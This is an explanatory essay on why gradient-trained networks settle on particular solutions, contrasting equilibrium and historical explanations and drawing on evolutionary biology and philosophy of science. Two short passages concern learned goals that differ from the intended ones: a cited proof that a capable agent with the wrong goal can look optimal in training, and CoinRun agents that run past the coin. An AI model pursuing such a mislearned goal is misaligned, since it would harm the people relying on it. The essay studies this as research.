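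The proof uses the determinant, which is x times the bottom right entry minus the product of the other two. If the starting matrices satisfy a balance condition similar to a² = b², gradient flow never changes the determinant's sign. Suppose the determinant starts positive, as it does half the time with common random starts. Once training has brought the off-diagonal entries to 1 and the bottom right entry down to 0.01, x must be above 100 to keep the determinant positive. As the loss goes to zero, x and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

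The result doesn't depend on the corner target being exactly zero. If the target is 0.01, the final x and the nuclear norm are both at least 100, while x = 0.01 would give a nuclear norm of 2. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only products of two matrices that start at a multiple of the identity, but the loss also approached zero in their experiments with other starting points.

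Razin and Cohen proposed that training minimizes rank instead, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) presents the same view. Every solution in the example has rank two, but a continuous measure called effective rank falls from 2 toward 1 as x grows. Razin and Cohen also found a tendency toward low rank in experiments on tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) gives results that support rank minimization in deep nonlinear networks.

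Effective rank is an awkward objective, however. No solution minimizes it, so training never reaches an optimum. It also doesn't predict the outcome from every starting point. Suppose one matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity and the other as the same multiple of the matrix that swaps two coordinates. Their product then has a negative determinant, and gradient flow converges to x = 0, the solution with the highest effective rank and the smallest nuclear norm.

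### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled out far more than norms, though for a different model. They trained one ReLU neuron from zero weights on three examples:

| Input | Target |
| --- | --- |
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s ≤ 0 and any γ ≥ 0. But γ affects which of these solutions training reaches. With γ = 0 the run ends at s = 0, with γ = 1 at about −0.04, and with γ = 5 at about −0.21. The third example changes the weights only while the neuron is active on it, and γ determines how far they move before the neuron switches off.

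If R depends only on the weights, it must have the same value at all these endpoints, because each one has to minimize R among the same candidates. Vardi and Shamir then rotated and rescaled the data, which rotates and rescales the endpoints in the same way. Combining the equalities from all these datasets shows that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

They also proved that gradient flow approximately minimizes the norm of such a neuron's weights. It never moves the weights further from any perfect solution, so a run that starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit ends with at most twice the smallest norm of any perfect solution.

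The impossibility results exclude different things:

| Result | Setting | What R cannot be | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Razin and Cohen | Filling in a matrix with a product of trained matrices | Any norm of the completed matrix, or any quasi-norm (a slightly looser measure of size) | A measure related to rank, or an R that depends on the start |
| Vardi and Shamir, one neuron | Squared error, weights starting at zero | Any function of the weights alone, unless it is constant away from zero | An R that depends on the data, or an approximate one |
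| Vardi and Shamir, one hidden neuron with an output weight | Squared error, weights starting near zero | Any function of the weights alone that does more than favor balance between the layers | The same |

All three concern gradient flow. The third also relies on an assumption that Vardi and Shamir supported with simulations but didn't prove.

### The triviality objection

If R can be any function, the adaptationist can always find one that fits the outcome. For a run that ends at B, let R be the distance from B. Then B minimizes L + R, but if the run had ended at C, one could have used the distance from C instead. Allowing R to depend on the data makes this even easier. Vardi and Shamir note that one could set R to 0 at the weights that training returns for a given dataset and to 1 everywhere else.

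These functions don't explain why training ended where it did, because writing them down requires knowing the endpoint. A useful R must be fixed before the run, and the same rule must work for many datasets. It should also predict what happens when the starting weights, the data or the learning rate change.

For gradient descent on the two-weight model, the distance from the starting weights meets these conditions. We can calculate it before training, and it works for any example the model can fit. It correctly predicts that moving the start from (0, 0) to (0, 3) moves the endpoint from A to (0.8, 3.4), but it fails to predict the endpoint if the program changes both weights equally. Rudoler and colleagues' penalty, which has one number per weight, fails the first condition because they could calculate those numbers only after the run.

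In some cases, no hidden objective R can exist. In an example by Damian, Ma and Lee, the weights cycle forever under SGD. R can't decrease all the way around the cycle, because it must return to its original value when the weights do.

### Free fitness

Evolutionary biology has a quantity much like L + R. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that some models of evolution have the same mathematics as thermodynamics. The models assume that mutations are so rare that nearly the whole population shares one genotype at a time. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* gives the long-run probability of each genotype as

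P = P₀e^(2NF), up to a constant factor

where F is its fitness, N is the population size, and P₀ is its probability without selection. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains the analogy: the logarithm of fitness corresponds to negative energy, and population size to the inverse of temperature.

*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* defines free fitness as the logarithm of the sum of e^(2NF) over all genotypes. For a single trait whose genotypes are equally fit, this is 2NF plus the logarithm of their number. Watanabe's free energy similarly combines fit with volume. Suppose one genotype produces trait X, 100 genotypes produce trait Y, and mutation alone would make all 101 equally likely. Suppose also that X has a fitness advantage of 0.0001. In a population of 10,000, this advantage adds 2 to X's free fitness, but the number of genotypes adds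 4.6 to Y's, so Y is about 14 times as probable as X. In a population of 100,000, the same advantage adds 20, so the population almost always has X.

The smaller population therefore usually has Y, the trait with the higher free fitness, but Y isn't an adaptation, because organisms with Y leave fewer offspring than organisms with X would. Y is common because mutation can produce it in more ways and selection is too weak to remove it. Sella and Hirsh also found that harmful substitutions are as frequent as beneficial ones in the long run, which would be surprising if maximizing free fitness meant adapting.

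*Optimization and variability can coexist* uses a similar formula for biological systems with many nearly optimal settings. It assumes that parameters vary as much as possible for a given average performance. Settings that perform equally well are then equally probable, so even an exact formula of this kind may not favor one over another.

Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, placed the analogy between evolution and statistical physics in a more general framework. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects that Sella and Hirsh's model ignores interactions between mutations, and that treating population size as inverse temperature is less justified. The analogy also can't cover all of evolution. Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, showed that fitness landscapes alone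 can't describe some of the forces in a general model of reproduction, variation and selection.

### The principle of least action

An older comparison comes from physics. If someone throws a ball straight up and catches it two seconds later at the same height, it rises about 4.9 meters. Newton's laws give this path moment by moment, from the ball's speed and the force of gravity. One can also find it by comparing the action of every path that leaves the hand and returns in two seconds. The action is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time, and it is lowest for the path the ball takes.

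The fact that the ball's path minimizes the action doesn't show that the ball took it for that reason, because Newton's laws give the same path without using the action. Some people still take principles of this kind as evidence of purpose. In *Statistical Physics of Evolving Systems*, Annila (2021) argues that systems consume free energy in the least possible time and calls this their "final cause".

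### Benefit or redescription

When a programmer writes a penalty into the loss, we can explain a property of the trained model by the fact that it lowers the loss. For example, if the penalty is the sum of squared weights, the program calculates the gradient of that sum and adjusts the weights accordingly. Small weights then lower the loss, just as a good fit does.

Ordinary gradient descent computes only the gradient of the loss L. Barrett and Dherin's penalty appears when one compares gradient descent's steps with gradient flow, which no training program follows exactly. Rudoler and colleagues note that comparing the steps with −η∇L instead leaves no difference for a penalty to explain. Although the penalty correctly describes the effect of finite steps, the steps themselves move the weights.

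Such a description can still help explain the outcome. The rule that gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its start explains why the run from (0, 0) reached A rather than B, and it applies to every other start. But being close to (0, 0) doesn't benefit the network, and training doesn't compare A with B and keep the closer one.

An adaptationist may still call A optimal under R, but R comes from the training procedure. When each weight is a difference of two squares, for example, the scale of the starting weights determines whether R's optimum is close to A or to B. We have to look at the starting weights, the parameterization and the optimizer to identify R, and these already explain which solution training reaches.

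## Equilibrium explanations and step-by-step histories

An equilibrium explanation shows that an outcome would have followed from a wide range of starting points, while a causal-sequence explanation traces the events that actually led to it. When the two-weight model has a second training example, with input (1, 1) and target 3, A is the only perfect fit, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting weights. We can then explain why a run ended at A without knowing where it began. If the model has only the original example, we need to know the starting weights too.

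### Fisher's sex-ratio argument

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, illustrated the idea with R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many populations have about as many males as females. People had earlier seen a purpose in this balance. As Sober recounts in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the physician John Arbuthnot argued in 1710 that God makes slightly more boys than girls because more boys die young, which leaves equal numbers at the age of marriage.

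Fisher's argument does not depend on any such purpose. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many children as the females. If 100 males and 200 females produce 400 children, each male has four on average and each female has two. A pair with ten sons can expect 40 grandchildren, while a pair with ten daughters can expect only 20. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads, males become more common, and the advantage of having sons shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. When males are in the majority, parents who have daughters gain the advantage for the same reason. The population therefore approaches a 1:1 ratio from almost any starting ratio that includes both sexes.

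This assumes that sons and daughters take equal parental resources to raise. *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice, 2013) gives a more general formula. If a son takes C₁ resources to raise and a daughter takes C₂, the share of males settles at C₂/(C₁ + C₂). If sons took twice as much, a third of the population would be male.

The argument doesn't depend on what the ratio was in the year 1000 or how it changed afterward. Sober therefore held that the explanation isn't causal, because a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to the present one. In a passage Rice quotes, Sober wrote that the outcome would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired".

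Equilibria differ in how much they depend on where the system starts. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes Sober's scale from global equilibria, which a system reaches from practically any starting point, to increasingly local ones. The more local the equilibrium, the more information about the starting point an explanation has to include.

Fisher's argument also leaves open how sons and daughters are distributed among families, though it explains their ratio in the population. At 1:1, a son and a daughter bring the same expected number of grandchildren, so it makes no difference to selection whether every pair has equal numbers of each or half the pairs have only sons and the other half only daughters.

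### Are these explanations causal?

Many philosophers reject Sober's view that equilibrium explanations leave out the causes. In Michael Strevens's example, a ball released anywhere on the lip of a basin comes to rest at the lowest point. Pendergraft reports that Strevens thinks the equilibrium explanation describes the ball's actual path, but so abstractly that the description fits every path the ball could have taken.

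Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, argues that Sober looked for a cause that was too specific. On his account, the cause of today's ratio is that the population was never all male or all female, rather than that the ratio had some exact value in the year 1000. Fisher's argument shows why always having some of each sex is enough to produce a 1:1 ratio. Skow distinguishes the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those are reasons. If Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it, the window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw explains why the catch mattered, but it is not a reason why the window is intact.

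In 2007, Jaakko Kuorikoski defended a different causal reading, which Potochnik explains in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*. An equilibrium depends on lasting features of the system, and changing those features would change the equilibrium. Potochnik's example is a cup of coffee that has stood for hours in an office at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Its original temperature no longer matters, but in a warmer office it would have ended up warmer. On James Woodward's account, which ties causes to the effects of interventions, the room's temperature is therefore a cause of the coffee's temperature.

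Rice agrees with Sober. Adding more of one population's history would not help to explain why so many populations with different histories have the same ratio, but it should help if equilibrium explanations worked by giving a little information about the actual history. Rice adds that the models distort the causes they might seem to describe, for example by assuming an infinite population to eliminate drift. Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, also defend a non-causal reading. They discuss a model of bacteria that live in people for life, in which several linked equilibria correct disturbances, and argue that it does not allow the kind of intervention Woodward has in mind.

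Rice is right that more history doesn't always make a better explanation. But an idealized model with an infinite population still includes the resources needed to raise a son, and changing that amount would change the sex ratio. For neural networks, Kuorikoski's reading is more useful because it suggests an experiment. If the training data or the learning rate explains why nearly every run reaches the same solution, changing it should change the solution.

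### Reaching the curve and stopping at a point on it

The network with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)² needs both kinds of explanation. With very small steps, training keeps a² − b² constant, so four runs end as follows:

| Start (a, b) | a² − b² throughout | End (a, b) | Final ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 0) | 2.25 | (1.62, 0.62) | 1 |
| (2.5, 2) | 2.25 | (1.62, 0.62) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
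| (0, 1.5) | −2.25 | (0.62, 1.62) | 1 |

The last column has an equilibrium explanation. Whenever ab differs from 1, the slope of the loss pushes ab back toward 1, except at (0, 0), so training reaches the curve from every start that doesn't have a = −b. The position on the curve has no such explanation, because the loss is flat along the curve. If something moved the weights from (1, 1) to (1.62, 0.62), nothing would push them back. To match this case, the basin in Strevens's example would have to be a level gutter. A ball dropped into the gutter always settles at the bottom, but its position along the gutter depends on where it was dropped.

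Even so, explaining the final position doesn't require the exact start. The first two runs began far apart, on opposite sides of the curve, and ended at the same point because a² − b² was 2.25 in both. Skow's point about overly specific causes applies here. They ended at (1.62, 0.62) rather than (1, 1) because their weights started with an imbalance of 2.25. Apart from the sign of a + b, the other details of the start made no difference.

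Where training ends can depend on where it starts without depending on the path it takes. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on the examples (2, 1) with target 5 and (4, 2) with target 10. Every step moves the weights along the same direction, so from a given start, training ends at the same point whatever order the examples come in.

Changing the training procedure can change which kind of explanation works. With noisy labels, a² − b² shrinks toward zero, so all four runs in the table end up close to (1, 1). The position on the curve then has an equilibrium explanation too, even though the original loss is still flat along the curve.

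### Forking a training run

Larger networks rarely have a known conserved quantity that determines where training ends, so researchers measure path dependence by experiment. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

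| Network | Training images | How far into training a fork must come for the copies to stay connected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0 percent |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 percent |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3 percent |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16 percent |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 percent |

When Frankle and colleagues forked the larger networks at the very start, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Giving every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run made no difference, so the result isn't explained by later forks leaving the copies less time to separate. The table uses error on test images. With error on training images, ResNet-50 needed a later fork, and Inception-v3 never became stable in the range they tested. *Model Merging* (2026) still describes the outcome of training as settled early in this sense.

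ResNet-20's test accuracy hardly depended on its starting weights, averaging 91.7 percent across three sets with a standard deviation of 0.1. An equilibrium explanation therefore seems to fit the accuracy, but the region of weights where a run ends depends on its early history.

A barrier is an imperfect test of whether two copies learned different rules. In the two-weight model, A and C output 1 and 5 on the new input (0, 1), yet no barrier separates them because the whole line between them has zero loss. On the curve ab = 1, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function, but there is a barrier between them, because at the halfway point ab is about 1.56 and the loss is 0.16.

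### Changing a single weight

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the copies received different noise for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead disturbed one copy once, then trained both with identical data order and noise. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier between the copies at the end of training. The same small disturbances had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth the size of the starting weights to produce a barrier.

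The copies might have ended with the same neurons in a different order, which would create a barrier even if they computed the same function. Kwok and colleagues tested this by matching up the neurons, but the barriers did not shrink. The copies' internal activity also differed more when the barriers were larger. The researchers conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would remove the barriers. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, but doing both did not eliminate the effect.

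For such cases, Potochnik allows that tracing the specific process may be the only explanation, because a slight change to any of many factors would alter the outcome. To explain why a ResNet-20 run reached one region rather than another, we might need to know its starting weights to many decimal places. We would learn very little about other runs from that record, even though it would be accurate.

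Training is usually more stable when it starts from an already trained model, but longer initial training does not always make it more so. Kwok and colleagues took versions of the language model BERT from three points in its training and trained each one further on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version taken from the latest point was the least stable.

### Replaying evolution

Stephen Jay Gould imagined a similar experiment for the history of life. In a passage quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, he predicts that if "life's tape" were rewound to some point in the past and run again, the result would be radically different.

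Researchers can replay evolution on a small scale with bacteria, because they can freeze them and revive them later. Richard Lenski's long-running experiment follows twelve populations of *E. coli*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was abundant in its surroundings, after 15 years, while none of the other eleven had done so after 30. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population and reported in 2008 that citrate use evolved again more often from later samples than from earlier ones. This suggests that the population had already acquired some change that made citrate use easier to evolve.

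In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question how much the evolution of citrate use depended on historical contingency. Their group had earlier obtained citrate users much faster by selecting for them directly, so the trait's rarity may owe a good deal to the conditions of Lenski's experiment.

*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes two senses of "contingency": the same state can lead to different outcomes, or the outcome can depend on an earlier state. Networks show the first sense when copies forked at the start of training end in unconnected regions. They show the second when copies are forked later, because the region a copy reaches then depends on the weights at the fork and no longer on the noise that follows.

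The forked networks are a better example than the bacteria of history determining which of several equally good solutions is reached. The networks did about equally well, whereas a bacterial population that can use citrate has extra food and therefore an advantage over one that can't.

### How much history an explanation needs

Naomi Saphra's essay in The Gradient uses "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine a finished model without considering how it developed. Saphra compares this to an old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host. Only the evolutionary history shows that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird.

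Saphra's own research provides a better example. When Saphra's coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The runs might have become trapped in separate regions, or one cluster might have been an earlier stage on the way to the other, with some runs merely slower to get there. The researchers could not tell which from the finished models, so they looked at several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Models near the center of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other runs moved to the better cluster.

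Training history can also help connect a mechanism with an ability. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that in one kind of language model, an internal structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at some difficult grammar. That timing is evidence, but not proof, that the structure helped, and the essay acknowledges that causal claims require interventions.

One can object that most details of a training run make no difference, so recording them only obscures what matters. Frankle and colleagues found that after 3 percent of a ResNet-20 run, the order of the remaining data no longer affects which connected region the run reaches, which supports the objection for the later part of training. Rice's argument that leaving out causes can improve an explanation also supports it. Saphra partly agrees, telling Quanta that early events expected to matter sometimes don't. The essay also accepts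 that a finished model is enough to establish simple facts, such as which inputs activate a neuron.

The objection shows only that an explanation can leave out much of a run's history. The first 3 percent of training still affects which region ResNet-20 ends up in. Later details may also matter for explaining outputs on particular new inputs, because connected solutions can differ on them.

### A test for choosing between them

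Whether to look for an equilibrium or a history depends on the contrast, and one can find out by repeating the training:

1. Specify the outcome and its foil precisely enough to tell which of them a finished run has reached.
2. Repeat the run with many different starting weights and data orders. If nearly all the runs reach the same outcome, look for an equilibrium explanation. Then change the feature that supposedly produces the equilibrium and check that the outcome changes.
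3. If the runs divide between the outcome and the foil, fork one of them at successive checkpoints. Its explanation must cover the history up to the point after which the forks agree, and can omit the rest.
4. Look for the least detailed fact about that history that still predicts the outcome, as a² − b² does for the curve.

By this test, the CoinRun agents' habit of running past the coin calls for an equilibrium explanation, since it appeared across runs. In the parentheses task, changing only the starting weights or the data order could almost reverse a network's answers, so explaining why one such network follows the nested rule rather than the equal-count rule requires its training history. Its high accuracy on ordinary strings can be explained without that history, because every network in the experiment had it.

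Repeating a run can't show the effect of anything that all the repeats share. For example, gradient descent takes every run of the two-weight model from (0, 0) to A, but another optimizer can take it elsewhere. So the second step has to vary the optimizer and other settings as well as the seed. For large language models, outside researchers can seldom do even the first round of repeats. As Saphra points out, they rarely get access to checkpoints, and even more rarely to more than one training run.

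## What a non-adaptive explanation of solution choice must contain

Repeating a run many times tells us how often training reaches each solution, but not why. To explain the choice without appealing to the benefit of the chosen solution, one has to supply five things:

1. *The contrast.* Name the outcome and its foil.
2. *The available solutions.* List the solutions that would count as successful training.
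3. *Their probabilities.* Give the chance of each one under a stated training procedure with random starting weights and data order.
4. *A factor.* Name something that makes the outcome more probable than the foil.
5. *An intervention.* Change that factor alone and check that the probabilities move as predicted.

The loss determines which solutions are candidates. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a capable agent with the wrong goal can be among them. Suppose two goals call for exactly the same behavior in every training situation, but in some other situation the best behavior for one is very bad for the other. A capable agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is then also optimal in training. If training may return any capable agent that is optimal there, it may return this one, but the proof doesn't give the probability that it will.

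### A case with all five parts

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, come close to a complete explanation of one contrast. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add numbers modulo 31, and asked how many neurons in the first hidden layer take part. If a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

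(Σa_j)² / Σa_j²

This measure equals 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training with Adam and weight decay gave about 154, with little variation between seeds. A non-adaptive explanation must account for why the value is about 154 rather than close to 256.

They argue that weight decay keeps shrinking every neuron, and a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large enough to offset this. To test this, they rescaled the gradients of the neurons' incoming weights to the same size without changing their directions, and kept the data, starting weights, loss and optimizer the same. The effective number rose to about 254, while the training loss changed by only a few percent and the networks still added numbers by the same method. Leaving the gradients alone and scaling each neuron's weight decay to match its gradient had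 a similar effect, which is strong evidence that the balance between gradient and weight decay matters.

Rescaling the gradients of an already trained network also spread its computation over more neurons, so early training history can't be the main explanation. The solutions weren't equally good in every respect, since mean test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent when training used equal gradients from the start.

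### Candidate factors and what they predict

The alternatives to adaptation fall into six kinds, and each predicts something different when one part of training changes:

| Kind of factor | Change only | Prediction if this factor is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what can be built | The architecture, or the learning rate that limits sharpness | A foil that no seed had produced begins to appear |
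| Frequency of what is generated | The initialization scale | The mix of outcomes follows the new frequencies of functions among random weights |
| Volume | The number of training examples, all from the same source | The odds shift steadily toward the solution with the lower learning coefficient |
| Noise | The batch size | The mix of outcomes changes, and networks keep changing after the loss levels off |
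| History | The seed for the data order | Some runs switch solutions if the order changes early, but not if it changes late |
| By-product | The link between the trait and whatever training favors | The trait disappears and the loss stays the same |

The unused neurons in the addition networks are a by-product of weight decay. When Sager and colleagues changed training so that small gradients no longer led to shrinking weights, the networks no longer had unused neurons.

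Frequency and volume are easy to confuse. Suppose two functions both fit all the data, and random weights produce one ten times as often as the other. If training follows these frequencies, the odds stay at 10 to 1 as we add examples, provided both functions still fit. If training instead behaves like Watanabe's Bayesian learner and the functions' learning coefficients differ by 1/4, 100 times as many examples should multiply the odds in favor of the function with the smaller coefficient by about 3.2.

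Changing only one thing is also harder than it looks in the table. Training with smaller batches takes more steps to go through the same data, so two runs with different batch sizes and the same number of passes differ in both noise and number of steps. A larger initialization scale can move a network from feature learning to lazy training as well as change which functions are common.

### Which representations a network learns

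Levine asks for the probabilities directly in two open problems. One is about networks that learn the operation of a finite group, such as addition modulo 31 or performing two of the 24 reorderings of four objects in sequence. Trained networks solve such tasks with *irreducible representations*, or irreps. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller representations.

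For addition modulo 31, an irrep turns the number x into a rotation by kx/31 of a full circle, where k is its frequency. Frequency 0 doesn't rotate anything, and k and 31 − k are mirror images, so there are 15 useful pairs. Runs with different seeds use different pairs. Levine fixes the group and considers a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient flow with weight decay. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network uses each set of irreps, given its width and the strength of the decay. This specifies the contrast, the procedure and the probabilities to be found, but not the factor.

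He, Wang and colleagues solved part of a simpler version of this problem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). Their networks have squaring neurons and train without weight decay on the complete table of the group. Training first adjusts the direction of each neuron's weights and then their size. Using an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small, they proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep and its mirror image. For addition modulo an odd number, every such pair is equally likely. A neuron's starting weights contain a little of each irrep, and if these components start out suitably aligned, the neuron settles on the irrep with the largest starting component.

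In this approximation the neurons don't affect one another. With ten neurons and 15 pairs, any given pair would therefore be missing from about half of all networks, but with 256 neurons it almost never would be. Networks trained with weight decay typically use only a few frequencies, so weight decay probably accounts for much of the selection in Levine's version. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain, from the statistics of the training data, why weight decay suppresses some neurons in modular addition while others develop a dominant frequency.

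In groups where the order of the elements matters, the loss and the starting weights seem to favor different irreps. When He and colleagues trained networks on the group of 24 reorderings of four objects, neurons came to use higher-dimensional irreps more often, even though a neuron can lower the approximate loss further with a one-dimensional irrep than with a three-dimensional one. Their explanation is that a three-dimensional irrep has nine matrix entries, which typically gives it three times the squared magnitude of a one-dimensional irrep in random starting weights. They observed this preference but did not prove it, and the distribution for general groups remains an open question. One could test the explanation by drawing starting weights that give every irrep the same magnitude.

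### How often a network moves right

Levine's other problem is a one-dimensional version of the game CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate the best moves by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The coin is at the right end except in a fraction ε of episodes, when its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows "move right" in a situation where that rule disagrees with "go to the coin". The answer may depend on ε, the width of the network and the way the input encodes the scene.

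The two rules fit equally well only if ε is zero. Otherwise, moving right is sometimes a mistake, and the loss favors going to the coin if training lasts long enough.

For linear policies, Levine reports that the outcome depends on the encoding and not on the starting weights. Suppose the input is (1, c) when the coin is on the right and (1, −c) when it is on the left, and a positive output means "go right". If ε is zero, training uses only the input (1, c), and the weights grow in that direction from any starting point. On the input (1, −c), the output eventually has the same sign as 1 − c², so the policy moves right, away from the coin, when c = 0.5 and left, toward the coin, when c = 2. Rescaling the second input coordinate therefore reverses the result for every seed.

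The result extends to the standard infinite-width limits under certain conditions. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two hidden neurons and ε = 0. The starting weights might matter there. In a ReLU network, for example, a neuron that starts inactive on (1, c) gets no gradient and never changes, but it may be active on (1, −c). If c = 2, the neurons that did learn can become inactive on (1, −c), and the output on that input then depends entirely on neurons that training never changed.

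LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the kind of result Levine wants, but for a different task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, but the third number matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. If that fraction shrinks fast enough as d grows, then with very high probability SGD produces a two-layer network that is right on nearly all the examples where the third number matches the label and wrong on nearly all the others.

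In this case the network follows the shortcut because it learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the correct rule. But the shortcut fits the data slightly worse, so the two rules do not have equal loss. The theorem also covers only a limited training time. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a constant fraction of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

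As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a full solution to either of Levine's problems.

### Non-adaptive just-so stories

Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists were inventing what Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins call "just-so stories". An adaptationist can fairly reply that explanations such as "it was chance", "it was history" and "training prefers simple solutions" are just as easy to invent.

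It is easy to invent adaptive explanations for the addition networks. Networks that used fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had hardly used before. One could say that training leaves some neurons mostly unused so that they are available for new tasks, or that it uses fewer neurons because that is simpler. Neither explanation predicts that equalizing the gradients would spread the computation over the whole layer. And if ordinary training had produced the spread-out networks, one could have given an adaptive explanation for them too, because they tolerate the loss of random neurons better.

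Orzack and Sober proposed a fairer test in 1994. They asked whether selection alone predicts a trait accurately, and also whether a model that leaves selection out predicts it poorly. If so, selection is important for the trait. For networks, the equivalent of a selection-only model is one that uses only the loss and treats all solutions with the same loss alike. We can then add one other factor and measure how much the predictions improve.

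Knowing the starting weights doesn't always improve a prediction of which solution training selects. When the two-weight model has a second training example that only solution A fits, the loss alone is enough to predict A.

The parentheses task is different. Li and colleagues' 270 transformers all did well on ordinary strings, but only 66 accepted every test string. A model based only on success on ordinary strings would give each network a 24 percent chance of accepting every test string. If the model also includes the number of layers, the chance becomes 68 percent for one layer, 0 for two and 6 for three. This raises the log-likelihood of the 270 outcomes by about 74, whereas two extra parameters would add only about 1 by chance. The comparison isn't quite strict, because accuracy is only a rough substitute for loss, and the percentages come from the same networks they are meant to predict.

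Novick's criticism of the test also applies here, because comparing the solutions that ordinary training found can't explain why that training never produced hidden activity in the shape of an elephant.

Another difficulty is that every optimality model needs a list of competing forms, as Maynard Smith noted, and an adaptationist could narrow that list until the actual outcome is the only good solution left. The loss would then explain the outcome only because the list had excluded the equally good alternatives. To compare adaptive and non-adaptive explanations fairly, researchers should fix one list of solutions before the runs, use it for both, and score the predictions on new runs. Similarly, if someone picks a measure of simplicity after seeing which solution training selected, that choice counts as an adjustable part of the non-adaptive model.

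### Mixed causes and chance

Often several factors act together, and then it may make no sense to ask how much each contributed. In the difference-of-squares version of the two-weight model, for example, a smaller starting value α moves the solution toward B, but only because the two inputs differ in size. If the training input were (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), both weights would grow equally, and α would make no difference. So we can't credit a percentage of the result to α and the rest to the data, though we can say what changing either one would do.

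Biologists face the same problem. Sewall Wright argued that selection needs help from other factors to produce highly adapted organisms. For example, a population that isn't partly subdivided can get stuck at a moderately good form. Subdivision is then part of the explanation of a good adaptation, alongside selection.

In some cases, only a random draw explains why training produced one outcome rather than another. In the simplified version of modular addition, every pair of frequencies is equally likely. A particular neuron learned frequency 3 rather than 7 because of its starting weights, which came from a random number generator that favored neither. Nothing about the task, the loss or the training procedure explains why it learned one and not the other.

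Someone who knows the seed can usually reproduce the draw and trace the outcome to it. This can fail on hardware that adds numbers in a different order each time, because the rounding errors differ. If unrecorded rounding errors send a run to a different region, as Kwok and colleagues' single-weight changes did, we can give the probability of each outcome but can't explain why that run reached one rather than another.
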